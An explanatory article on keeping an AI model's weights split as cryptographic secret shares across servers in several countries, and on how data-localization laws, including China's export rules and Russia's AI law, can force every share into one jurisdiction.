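# How data-localization laws can put every share of an AI model's weights in one country

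## What are weight shares, and why would a developer keep them in different countries?

Data-localization laws require certain data to stay inside a country or to be processed there. By early 2023, 40 countries had 96 such measures in force, according to *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a study for the OECD. Most cover personal data, company accounts, bank and telecoms records, or government files. But a question typed into a chatbot is also data, and it has to travel to a machine that can answer it, so a government that decides where data may go also has some say in where AI models run.

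To answer a user, a server needs the model's *weights*, the numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training until the program gave useful answers. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove the limits its developer built in. A developer with customers abroad often wants servers near them, and sometimes must put them there. A foreign government could take the weights from any of those servers, by court order or by force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) repeats a warning that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build, and proposes keeping a model's weights in a small number of physical locations.

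A developer can use cryptography to split a model's weights into random-looking pieces, called *shares*, and put them on servers in several countries. The servers can then run the model together without any of them ever holding the full weights. A government that seized the server in its own country would get only random-looking data that doesn't reveal the weights.

### Cutting a secret into pieces

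The technique is much older than today's AI. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses points on a curve instead. In the simplest case, where any two holders can recover the secret, the curve is a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point leaves every possible height equally likely.

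The *reconstruction threshold* is the number of pieces needed to reconstruct the secret. Fewer pieces contain no information about the secret, so a thief couldn't work it out from them even with a more powerful computer.

That is a stronger property than cutting a model into pieces provides. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each of several parties a different subset of the real weights, and measured how much training a party would need to restore the model's performance from an incomplete set. The amount depended less on how many weights were missing than on which ones. A party holding some of the real weights has a head start on rebuilding the model, which a secret share would not give it.

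### A worked example with three servers

Software converts a user's prompt into numbers before the model processes it. Running the model then consists largely of multiplying weights by such numbers and adding up the products. Suppose one weight is 37 and one number from the prompt is 5. The developer wants to compute 37 × 5 without letting any one server see the 37 or the 5.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so whenever a result is above 100, we subtract 101 until it is between 0 and 100. For example, 138 becomes 37 and 106 becomes 5.

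The developer splits the weight 37 into three shares by drawing 12 and 58 at random and then picking 68, so that the three add up to 138, which is 37 modulo 101. The user's device splits the prompt value 5 the same way, into 20, 30 and 56, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101. Each of the three servers receives two shares of each number: the first and second, the second and third, or the third and first.

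| Server | Weight shares | Prompt shares | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 58 | 20, 30 | 12×20 + 58×20 + 12×30 = 1,760 | 43 |
| B | 58, 68 | 30, 56 | 58×30 + 68×30 + 58×56 = 7,028 | 59 |
| C | 68, 12 | 56, 20 | 68×56 + 12×56 + 68×20 = 5,840 | 83 |

The operator of server A can add 12 and 58 to get 70, but cannot determine the weight without the missing share. If that share is 68, the weight is 37. If it is 20, the weight is 90. Each possible weight from 0 to 100 corresponds to exactly one possible missing share, and all are equally likely. Servers A and B together hold 12, 58 and 68, which they can add to recover the weight. The same is true of A with C and of B with C, so the reconstruction threshold is two. *PraxiMLP* (2025), which uses a variant of this scheme, also notes that any pair of parties holds all three shares.

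To see why the multiplication works, write 37 × 5 as (12 + 58 + 68) × (20 + 30 + 56). Multiplied out, that is nine small products. The rule in the table's fourth column comes from *PUMA* (2023), a system for running language models on three servers, and it allots three of the nine products to each server so that every product turns up exactly once. The results 43, 59 and 83 sum to 185, which is 84 modulo 101. And 37 × 5 is 185, which is also 84. (That the two totals agree even before the subtraction is an accident of these numbers.)

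The results are shares of the answer, one per server. Before the model's next layer, every server must again hold two neighbouring shares, so each server passes its result to a neighbour. It cannot send the result as it is, because Server C, for example, already holds 12 and 20, and receiving A's 43 would give C's operator an equation linking the two shares that C lacks. The servers therefore first add random masks that cancel out, such as 7, 40 and 54, which sum to 101, or zero modulo 101. A now sends 50, B sends 99 and C sends 36. These still add up to 185, and none of them means anything on its own.

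Working systems differ from the example mostly in scale. The example counts modulo 101, while PUMA counts modulo a power of two, which suits computer hardware. Weights are usually fractions, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes the standard method of multiplying them by a power of two and rounding to whole numbers. With four binary places, 0.75 becomes 12. Between the multiplications, a model also applies steps such as "replace a negative number with zero". A server cannot tell from its own shares whether a hidden number is negative, so these steps need extra rounds of messages between the servers, which account for much of the method's overhead.

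### Every weight share needs a prompt share beside it

Server A computed 43 from its two shares of the weight, 12 and 58, and its two shares of the prompt value, 20 and 30. Without the 20 and 30, A would have nothing to multiply its weight shares by. A machine that holds weight shares but receives no prompt shares can keep a backup, but it cannot help answer questions.

Nor is this a quirk of using three servers. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, describe a design with two, in which every number has just two shares and rebuilding takes both. Before the calculation starts, each server gets shares of three prepared numbers: a random *a*, a random *b* and their product *c*. To multiply a weight *x* by a prompt value *y*, the servers reveal to each other only the differences *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are. They then use the identity

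*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*),

and each server computes its own part of the right-hand side. To form its part of the two differences a server needs a share of *x* and a share of *y*, so again weight and prompt meet on every machine. In deeper layers the servers no longer multiply weights by the prompt itself, but they do multiply them by intermediate values computed from the prompt, and hold those as shares as well.

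The pairing matters only when the weights are secret, and in much of the published research they are not. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) assumes public weights, so each server can hold a full copy and multiply its prompt shares by them without sending a message. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating directly on encrypted data, to keep the user's prompt encrypted, but the server holds the weights unencrypted. Both are forms of *private inference*, which means running a model on shared or encrypted inputs, but they protect only the user's prompt. A developer worried about a host government needs a method that also hides the weights, as in *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025), where three servers hold shares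 of both the weights and the input of a small language model.

### Why the share holders must not collude

Under its stated assumptions, PUMA is secure against an adversary who controls at most one of the three servers and reads everything on it but still follows the protocol. Cryptographers call the one-server limit the non-collusion assumption. If two operators combine their files, they can reconstruct the weights, and the third operator may not notice.

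Security then depends on who the operators are and who can give them orders. A University of Waterloo lecture gives the example of three parties that all rent their machines in one cloud company's data centre. They are trusting that company not to look inside, and if they trust it that far, they could have used a single machine. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer who rents machines from several cloud companies still administers all of them, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials gets every share. As a good approximation of independence, the paper recommends giving control to different organisations, on different clouds and different hardware, "potentially even in different geographic locations".

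A government can lawfully order several companies to hand over their shares at once, while a thief would have to steal them undetected. Suppose server A is in Canada, B is in Germany and C is in Japan. A Canadian court can order A's operator to hand over 12 and 58. To get 68, the Canadian government also needs help from Germany or Japan, and either may refuse. If all three servers are in Canada, one order per operator is enough. Developers therefore spread the shares so that no one country's legal system reaches enough servers to meet the reconstruction threshold. Shamir recommended his scheme for "a group of mutually suspicious individuals", a description that also fits countries.

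Keeping shares in different countries helps only if different companies operate the servers. In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) describes US policy as using the CLOUD Act, a statute on access to data held by service providers, to assert legal access wherever the data sit. If one American company runs the servers in Canada, Germany and Japan, an American order to that company might reach all three. It would be safest if the operators also had different home governments. The developer's own country is a special case, since the developer trained the model and presumably keeps a whole copy there. Splitting the weights therefore protects them from the governments that host the servers but does little against the developer's home government.

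Shamir's paper also describes how the owner of a secret can issue new shares without changing the secret. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so if a developer did this every month, a government that got one server's shares in January and another's in June could not use them together to recover the model. However, the three-server multiplication needs all three results, so any host government could stop the service by unplugging its server, even though it could not take the model.

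### Whether anyone runs a large model this way

No published work shows a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, running on weight shares held in different countries, though a developer could do this without telling anyone. The published systems run much smaller models. PUMA's main demonstration used LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion weights, and SecureRouter and FuseFSS report results on older and smaller language models. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) judges the cryptographic methods impractical for interactive services because of the delay they add, and calls the requirement of independent, non-colluding operators "difficult to satisfy in many practical deployments". GELO presents a rival method, which is a reason to discount its verdict a little, but SecureRouter, which itself works with shared weights, also calls the existing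 systems slow and costly.

Policy researchers still treat the idea as a proposal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the problem of sharing control of a model so that nobody can run it without the others' agreement. It mentions splitting each parameter into shares for several shareholders as one possible solution. The same passage calls for further proofs of concept of a different method, from Martic and colleagues, in which each party holds a different subset of the real weights.

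Splitting trust between organisations works in practice for simpler jobs. Dauterman and colleagues describe how Firefox collects usage statistics through two servers, its own and one belonging to the non-profit ISRG, so that neither sees an individual's data. American COVID-19 exposure statistics used a similar arrangement. The difficulties in these projects were mostly with people and procedures. Engineers had to test and debug across organisations with no common release process, and Meta at first needed months to bring a new advertiser into a comparable system. A developer placing shares with operators in three countries should expect the same difficulties, and the computation would be far heavier.

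### Storage rules, processing rules and transfer restrictions

The localization laws that bear on such an arrangement impose different kinds of rules. A *storage rule* fixes where data, or a copy of it, must be kept. Britain's Companies Act, for example, lets a firm keep its accounting records abroad as long as a copy stays in the United Kingdom. A *processing rule* fixes where computing on the data must happen. Under Australia's law on electronic health records, the operator of the national system may process information abroad only if it contains nothing personal or identifying, so patient data must be handled in Australia. A *transfer restriction* lets data leave the country under certain conditions. A Brazilian bank, for example, may use a cloud service abroad if, among other conditions, Brazil's central bank has an agreement to exchange information with the supervisor there.

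Some writers count all three as localization. *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, divides them into "strict" and "conditional" restrictions and counts both because they raise the cost of sending data out, which tends to keep it in the country. The OECD's economists count only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically. By that narrower definition, more than two thirds of the measures in force in early 2023 combined local storage with a ban on transfers, the most restrictive type. Outside the OECD, the proportion was 91%.

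The distinction between storing and processing matters to a developer with weight shares abroad, but the OECD's categories do not cleanly separate the two. *A preliminary mapping of data localisation measures* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Casalini and Porras, 2022) described the middle category as a duty to keep a copy at home, with transfers abroad allowed on set conditions. A year later, Del Giovane and colleagues described the same category as a duty to store *and process* at home, again with conditional transfers. Both papers note that a complete ban on transfers amounts to a processing rule in practice, because nobody can compute abroad on data that may not leave. So the two-thirds figure is a fair guide to how many measures keep computing at home, but a developer can learn very little from a label like "storage requirement" without reading what the law allows to be sent abroad.

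### What governments say they want

States give several reasons for these rules, and the easiest to defend is access for their own authorities. Tax offices, bank supervisors, security services, courts and police all need records, and serving a warrant on a company with servers in the country is simpler than making a request to a foreign government. But access does not require localization. Denmark used to make firms keep their bookkeeping in the country, with conditions for storing it abroad. In 2015 it replaced this rule with a duty to make the records available to Danish authorities on demand. Mexico asks telecoms companies for real-time access to certain data without specifying where the data should be stored.

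Localization laws can also aim to protect data from foreign governments, and a promise of access cannot satisfy that aim. The OECD's list includes keeping sensitive data from "distrusted agents or governments". Geist's account of American policy shows why this worry has grown. The United States asserts a right to reach data held abroad and uses trade policy against countries that try to move their data out of its reach. A developer that splits its model's weights has much the same fear of a foreign government with power over the servers, but it responds by spreading the weights across countries, while a state that localizes keeps its citizens' data at home.

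Another reason for localization is to help domestic industry. Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists development of the digital industry among the purposes of data restrictions, alongside national security and access to information. Governments seldom give this as their main reason, and Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may cite cybersecurity when its real aim is to protect local firms. Over 70% of the companies that answered an OECD–WTO questionnaire saw no link, or were unsure of one, between localization and goals such as innovation, privacy or security, though their scepticism is not surprising because they pay for these rules. A government's motive matters to an AI developer because a government that wants access for its police might accept guaranteed access to prompts and answers, but one that wants data centres built on its territory will not.

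## How can a law about data decide where the weights must be?

A localization law can decide where a model's weights stand without mentioning them. It only has to decide where prompts go, because a server that runs a model on shares needs a share of the prompt beside its share of the weights. Take an imaginary country, M, where a developer wants to offer a model that runs on three servers, each holding weight shares. M's law brings every weight share into M if it works like this:

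1. The law covers what people in M type into the model.
2. It fixes where computing on that data happens, and not only where someone must keep the data.
3. It treats a share of a prompt as the data itself.
4. Every server that computes on the prompt must therefore stand in M.
5. The same servers hold the weight shares, so all the weight shares are in M too.
6. M's government can therefore reach all of them and rebuild the weights.

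If any one of these steps fails, the developer can leave the shares spread across several countries.

### Where the chain can break

The OECD finds that many localization laws cover only particular sectors, such as finance or telecoms. Even a narrow law can bring the whole model into the country, unless the developer turns the covered prompts away. If M's law covers only medical data, a request for a poem can go to servers anywhere, but the servers in M that answer medical questions need the same weights as servers that answer everything. The user's device or the app also has to sort the prompts before splitting them, because the servers receive only shares, which don't reveal whether a prompt is a medical question or a poem.

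A law can require data to be stored in a country without requiring it to be processed there. *From data localisation to AI localisation* (Shivam, 2026) gives the example of an Indian company that keeps its customer records in an Indian data centre while an AI service with servers elsewhere processes its prompts. If M's law requires only that kind of storage, a database in M can hold the prompts, and the servers that hold the weights can stay where they are.

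A single share of a prompt looks like a random number, so it matters whether M's regulator counts it as the user's data. If it doesn't, the user's device could split the prompt in M and send the shares to three countries without breaking the law. But a regulator who considered the three shares together might well count them as the user's data, since the servers that receive them could pool them and read the prompt.

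If every computing server is in M, all the weight shares are in M too, because weight shares are paired with prompt shares. M's lawmakers don't have to require this. A developer can't avoid it by keeping one vital weight share on a machine abroad that never receives a prompt share. If the servers in M can answer prompts without that machine, they already hold enough to rebuild the weights. Anyone who controls all of them can make them multiply a hidden weight by 1 and add up the results, which gives the weight.

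The last step can fail if M's government has no legal power to order the operators to hand anything over, or if M's courts would stop it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, makes the related point that a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control the machines or data in it. A developer would be unwise to rely on these legal limits for long, because M's parliament can pass a new law in a few months, and by then the shares are already in the country.

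### Counting the servers a government can compel

Let *t* be the reconstruction threshold and *r* the number of share-holding servers whose operators a particular government can compel to hand over the contents. The weights are safe from that government if *r* is smaller than *t*.

Servers on a government's own territory usually count towards *r*, and so do servers abroad whose operators have to obey its orders, as American cloud companies may have to under the CLOUD Act. The developer has to do the count separately for each government and for any group of governments that might pool what they get.

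In the earlier example, the developer split the weight 37 into 12, 58 and 68. With a threshold of two, each server holds two of the three shares. If M lets the developer keep one server in Canada and the other two are in M, then *r* is 2, which equals the threshold, and M's government can add 12, 58 and 68 without using the server in Canada. The weights are safe only if at most one of the three servers is in M.

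With a threshold of three, however, each server gets a single share, and the two in M hold 12 and 58, which add up to 70. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 100, so M's government learns nothing about the weight, and one server in Canada is enough to protect it. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) built CrypTen, software that works this way for any number of servers. Its security proof holds even if all but one of the servers pool what they have, provided they follow the protocol.

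The higher threshold slows the computation. A server with one share of each number can't work out products like 12 × 30 when the 30 is on another machine, so the servers need prepared random numbers and extra messages. In tests on text classification and speech recognition, CrypTen was roughly 300 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary software. Two parties needed 8.47 seconds to classify an image with a vision transformer, a relative of today's language models. Knott and colleagues ran all the parties on one machine, so putting a server in Canada would add a delay for every message that crosses the ocean.

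None of this helps if M's law requires all three servers to be in M. Then *r* is 3, and M's government can rebuild the weights under either threshold. Adding servers doesn't help either, because with ten servers and a threshold of ten, the law would require all ten to be in M.

### Six rules for the same market

Small differences in the wording of real laws decide whether the servers have to move. The table shows what six kinds of rule would mean for the three servers, assuming each rule covers prompts and counts a share of a prompt as data.

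| Rule in M | Where the three servers may stand | Servers M's government can compel |
|---|---|---|
| A copy kept at home | Anywhere | Only those the developer chooses to put in M |
| Storage only at home | Anywhere, if they erase the prompt shares after answering | Only those the developer chooses to put in M |
| First recording at home | Anywhere, once a database in M has recorded the prompt | Only those the developer chooses to put in M |
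| Processing at home | All in M | All three |
| A domestic operator | Anywhere | All three by legal order, but M can't seize servers abroad |
| A domestically owned data centre | In buildings that companies from M own, usually in M | Up to three, through the owner |

Under the first rule, the copy in M may be live or updated from time to time. ICRIER's *Data Flows and Data Localisation* calls this mirroring. Sweden's accounting law, which makes firms keep their records in the country for seven years, is an example from the time of paper records. For a model that runs on shares, the user's app has to make the copy, because no server abroad has the whole prompt. This leaves a readable copy of the prompts in M, so M's users lose privacy, but the weights are no less secure.

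If data may be stored *only* in M, a foreign server may process the prompt but not keep it. India's central bank has a rule of this kind for payment data, which according to Shivam allows some processing abroad if the data return to India within a set time. Chat services usually keep intermediate results from earlier in a conversation so that the model needn't reread everything with each new message. To comply, foreign servers would have to delete those results after every answer, and the app would have to resend the conversation. If M's regulator decided that holding a share in memory for a few seconds counts as storage, the rule would become a processing rule.

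If the law requires data to be recorded first at home, the user's device must send the prompt to a database in M, and the shares go abroad from there instead of straight from the device. Any of these three rules may come with a transfer restriction, and the developer must then meet its conditions too.

A rule that data must be processed in M is the last step in putting every share there, and complying with it requires no unusual technology. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while people use it, reports that four vendors already sell inference confined to chosen regions, and rates the practice "currently deployable". The developer also has to keep its spare servers in M, because a system breaks residency rules as soon as it shifts requests to another region at a busy time, as Alistair Macrae of the security firm e2e-assure warns in TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires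 extending governance to AI layer*. M therefore ends up with more copies of the shares than the three servers need. Placing the servers in different cities doesn't change the number of shares in M. Amazon, for example, sends requests made through its India service to either Mumbai or Hyderabad, and Indian law applies in both.

The last two rules are about nationality. If M requires a company from M to operate each server, the servers could be in Canada, Germany and Japan, and M's government could still order all three operators to send it their shares. German law might forbid the operator in Germany to obey, and M's police can't seize the server in Japan, so *r* is somewhere between 0 and 3. A cautious developer would assume 3. Canada, Germany and Japan can also each seize the one server on their own soil.

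A data centre's owner may have no password to the machines inside, but it controls the doors and the power supply, and it can let government technicians in to copy the machines' contents. If the buildings are in M, the ownership rule has about the same effect as a processing rule. If companies from M own suitable buildings abroad, the developer could use those, and the count would again depend on how well M's orders work abroad.

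Laws can combine these rules. Under Russia's AI law, in force since 1 September 2026, a developer can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for its model, which may bring state support and protected markets. According to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026), the developer must be a Russian legal entity, and the model's answers must be generated and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. This condition covers answers and not prompts, but it still puts every share of the weights in Russia, because the servers that produce the shares of an answer also hold the shares of the weights.

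### A helper that supplies only random numbers

Even under a strict processing rule, a third-party machine, often called a dealer, can stay abroad. It supplies the prepared numbers *a*, *b* and their product *c* that the two-server method uses up in each multiplication. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the dealer as handing out numbers that don't depend on the input and taking no part in the computation. Since the dealer never receives a prompt or a share of one, a law about where prompts are processed doesn't apply to it.

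Suppose two servers in M hold the weight 37 as 12 and 25, and a helper in Switzerland draws *a* = 30 and *b* = 9, so *c* = *ab* = 270, or 68 modulo 101. The prompt value is 5. The servers reveal to each other the differences 37 − 30 = 7 and 5 − 9 = −4, or 97 modulo 101. They then compute 68 + 7×9 + 97×30 + 7×97 = 3,720, which is 84 modulo 101, the same answer as before. M's government can get the weight without this computation. It orders both operators to hand over their shares and adds 12 and 25. The helper holds no share of the weight, so it doesn't help protect it.

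The helper could refuse to send more triples, the prepared numbers that the servers use to multiply. In *ORQ* (2025), a system for analysing private data, each triple is safe to use only once, like the key in a one-time pad, so the servers need a new one for every multiplication. Without new triples, the service in M would stop. But a government that has rebuilt the weights can run the model on ordinary machines, without the helper or the shares.

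The helper's location matters when the servers are in different countries, because the helper knows that *a* is 30 and both servers know that the difference is 7. A government that can compel the helper and one server can add the two numbers and get 37. The same is true of CrypTen, whose security proof assumes the helper is trusted. In the arrangement with two servers in M, one in Canada and a threshold of three, the weights are safe only if M can't compel the helper either. Servers can also make the triples themselves, without a helper, though *ORQ* describes this as expensive.

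### Why fresh shares don't help

Regularly replacing the shares doesn't protect the weights either when one government can reach every holder, because it can collect all the current shares. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a scheme for splitting a signing key in which the holders replace their shares by making random shares of zero and adding them to the old ones. The method works for weights too. Adding 40, 90 and 72, which sum to zero modulo 101, to the shares 12, 58 and 68 gives new shares of 52, 47 and 39, which still sum to 37 modulo 101. Combining the old 12 with the new 47 and 39 gives 98, so a mix of old and new shares doesn't recover the weights.

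Refreshing the shares protects that signing key only against a slow attacker, because learning the key requires breaking into a threshold of holders between one refresh and the next. A hacker who has to find a way into three companies may need months. But if all three operators are in M, its government can send them letters on the same morning demanding their shares. Those shares would come from the same refresh period and could be combined, even with hourly refreshes.

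A government that can give the operators orders might not need to collect their shares quickly. Refreshing works only if the operators delete their old shares, and *Pivot* (2026), a scheme for protecting a shared master key, makes that deletion an explicit step. The government could order the operators to skip that step, then collect January's shares from all of them in June.

### Serving several such countries

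Suppose two more countries, N and O, also require data to be processed at home. The developer now needs a complete set of three servers in each country, nine in all, and M, N and O can each rebuild the model alone. If the three laws were storage rules instead, the developer could serve all three countries from a single set, with one server in each, and no government could rebuild the model without another's help. The developer would then only have to trust that no two of the governments will cooperate, instead of having to trust each of them.

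Each additional country adds a risk that the others can't offset. If, for illustration, each government independently had a 5% chance of taking the weights over some period, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 14% with three countries and 40% with ten. One success is enough, because a developer can replace stolen shares but can't take back weights that someone has already rebuilt, and the government that has them could pass them on to anyone.

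The developer could save some work by using the same split in M and N, so that server A in N holds the same shares as server A in M. This makes no difference to the governments of M and N, since each already has a full set, but it can help a third government obtain the weights. Suppose an American company runs server A in M and server B in N, other companies run the remaining servers, and the threshold is two. If both countries use the split 12, 58 and 68, an American order to that one company yields 12 and 58 from server A and 58 and 68 from server B, which together are enough to reconstruct the weight.

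If N uses the fresh split 52, 47 and 39 instead, the American government gets 12 and 58 from one set and 47 and 39 from the other. Shares from different sets can't be combined, so the weight could still be any number. A developer that serves several of these countries should therefore split the weights separately for each one and count, for each split, the shares a government can reach.

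## What do China's rules require?

China's general data laws set where companies must store certain data and under what conditions they may send it abroad. None of them contains a general rule that data must be processed in China. But a foreign server can't compute on a prompt without receiving it, or a share of it, so the conditions for sending data abroad determine how many of a developer's servers can stay outside China. These conditions are strict for operators of critical infrastructure and fairly light for most other companies. The provider of a chatbot open to the public must also file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

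### The storage rule for critical infrastructure

China's main data-localization rule is Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law, which was Article 37 until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store in China the personal information and important data that they collect or generate there, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If business needs make it "truly necessary" to provide some of the data abroad, the operators must first pass a security assessment. The article doesn't mention processing.

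Article 33 lists the sectors: telecoms and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government. It also covers any other system whose failure or data leaks could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. Under a 2021 regulation, the authority in charge of each sector identifies the operators and notifies them.

"In China" here means the mainland. CSET's translator explains that China considers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan part of the country but outside the territory the law refers to. A server in Hong Kong therefore counts as abroad.

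The amendment kept the storage duty but changed the penalty for breaching it. An operator that stored such data abroad used to risk a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Article 71 now refers the offence to other laws, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. The amendment also exposes more foreign companies to liability by extending the law from overseas attacks on critical infrastructure to any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, as Zhang (2026) of the Law Library of Congress notes.

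The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, extends the storage duty to some companies outside critical infrastructure. Its Article 40 binds anyone who handles personal information on more people than a number set by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Lawyers commonly took that number to be one million because of the CAC's 2022 export rules. Those rules singled out companies that handled data on a million people or more, according to the CAC's answers to journalists, *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*. In 2024 the CAC replaced that test with one based on how many people's data a company sends abroad, and the number for storage became unclear.

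Two draft rules include data-localization duties. The consultation on the first, for large online platforms, closed on 22 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft Regulation on Protection of Personal Information* (2025). The second came out on 7 August 2026, and its consultation closed a month later. It covers companies that handle data on at least 10 million people, run significant internet services or several lines of business, and have a significant effect on matters such as national security or the economy. According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), these companies would have to store personal information in mainland data centres whose legal representative or ultimate controller is a Chinese national. They could still use the normal export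 routes. But if a company failed to correct violations, regulators could order it to entrust its processing of personal information to a data centre that meets these conditions. Any servers that held shares of a model's weights and handled prompts from that company's users would then have to move to China.

### The routes out of the country

Under Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that wants to send personal information abroad can use one of three main routes. It can pass a security assessment by the CAC, sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or get a certificate from an approved body. Under Article 39, it must also tell the people concerned who will receive their data and why, and get their separate consent. Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translates the CAC rules that determine which route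 applies.

| What leaves China in a calendar year | Critical infrastructure operator | Any other company |
|---|---|---|
| Any important data | Assessment | Assessment |
| Personal information on 1 million people or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Assessment | Contract or certificate |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | Assessment | No procedure |
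| Sensitive information on 10,000 people or more | Assessment | Assessment |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Assessment | Contract or certificate |

The rows on personal information exclude sensitive information, which has its own two rows. The Beijing Lawyers Association's practice guide *律师办理数据出境法律业务操作指引（2024）* (2024) lists health, financial accounts, religion, biometrics, movements and anything about children under 14 as sensitive. People often type such information into chatbots. If 200,000 people in China used a foreign-hosted model and 5% of them asked about their own illness, those 10,000 people would be enough to require an assessment. The app would have to recognise such prompts on the user's device before splitting them.

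Some exports need none of the three routes. A company may send personal information abroad when this is truly necessary for a contract with the person concerned, and the rules give examples such as hotel bookings and cross-border payments. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the CAC said these examples aren't exhaustive but that companies should read the exemptions narrowly. A developer could argue that a chatbot subscription is a contract and that its servers happen to be abroad, but the argument is weak on necessity. A foreign hotel can't take a booking without the guest's name, whereas a developer could answer the same prompt from a server in Shanghai. It keeps the servers abroad to protect its weights, and the user doesn't need it to do that.

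*Important data* is a separate category, and it doesn't have to concern any person. The Data Security Law of 2021, which binds everyone who handles data in China, requires the authorities to draw up catalogues of data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Under Article 31, the Cybersecurity Law governs exports of important data by critical infrastructure operators, and the CAC's rules govern exports by everyone else. Both require an assessment. A company need not apply for one until an authority has notified it, or publicly announced, that its data are important. It then has two months to apply and must stop the exports until the assessment is complete. A company that relied on a foreign-hosted model for such data would lose the service during that time.

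The CAC approves many applications. SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports in *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies* that the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. Of these, 44 involved important data, and 7 of the 44 failed. The CAC approved 325 of the 509 items of important data in those 44 assessments, or 64%. The odds for a new applicant are probably lower, since companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply.

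China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024), which outrank the CAC's rules and have been in force since 1 January 2025. They bind anyone who handles electronic data over networks in China, and some companies abroad that handle the personal information of people in China. Article 35 repeats the export routes and exemptions and adds an exemption for exports that a legal duty requires. Article 37 repeats the assessment for important data. These articles govern exports but don't require a company to do its computing in China.

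### When a foreign server receives a prompt

A developer might hope to satisfy these rules by keeping the prompts in a Chinese database and letting the servers in Canada, Germany and Japan fetch their shares from it. That is still an export. The regulator's guide to filing standard contracts, *个人信息出境标准合同备案指南（第二版）*, lists three kinds of conduct that count:

- A company transmits data that it collected or generated in China to a place abroad.
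- It stores the data in China, but someone abroad can look them up, retrieve, download or export them.
- A company abroad handles the personal information of people in China in circumstances that the Personal Information Protection Law covers, such as offering them a product or service.

Together, these kinds cover every way a prompt could reach a foreign server. If a user's device in Shanghai sends the prompt's shares straight to Canada, Germany and Japan, the third kind applies, even if the developer has no office in China. All of this assumes that a share of a prompt counts as the data itself, which the guide doesn't address.

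Remote access from abroad can count as an export even when every server is in China. Suppose a developer puts all three servers in Shanghai and manages them from California. If its engineers can open the stored prompts from California, that is an export. If they fly to Shanghai and read the same files without sending them abroad, it isn't, because according to the CAC's October 2025 answers, what matters is where the access takes place. To avoid exporting data, the developer would have to lock its own staff out of the users' data or station some of them in China, and that gives the local company running the machines more control over the machines.

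A company also can't divide up its users to stay below a threshold. An app with 1.5 million Chinese users, for example, couldn't avoid the assessment by covering 500,000 under each of three contracts. This ban applies to dividing up users, not to splitting one prompt into shares. A company that uses the standard contract must consider filing an updated version when the recipient or the location of a server changes. Moving one weight share from Germany to Japan could therefore require the company to submit all its documents again.

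### AI services open to the public

The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, including through an API. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice this covers general chatbots. Providers file through their local CAC office, so a foreign developer needs a company in China to file. Apps that only call a model already on file have a lighter registration procedure. Under a 2024 technical document on the security of these services, a provider that builds on someone else's foundation model must use one that is on file.

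If a developer tries to avoid these requirements by offering its model from abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against the service, which in practice means blocking it. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law provides a similar power against prohibited information from outside China.

The Measures don't require a filed model to run in China. In principle, a Chinese company could file a foreign model and send its users' prompts to servers in three other countries. But it would be exporting its users' data, and a popular chatbot soon passes a million users, the point at which the company needs an assessment. The CAC receives the filing and conducts the assessment, so it could press for servers in China at either stage, even though no article requires them.

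The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A firm whose employees use a foreign model for their own work therefore has to follow only the data rules.

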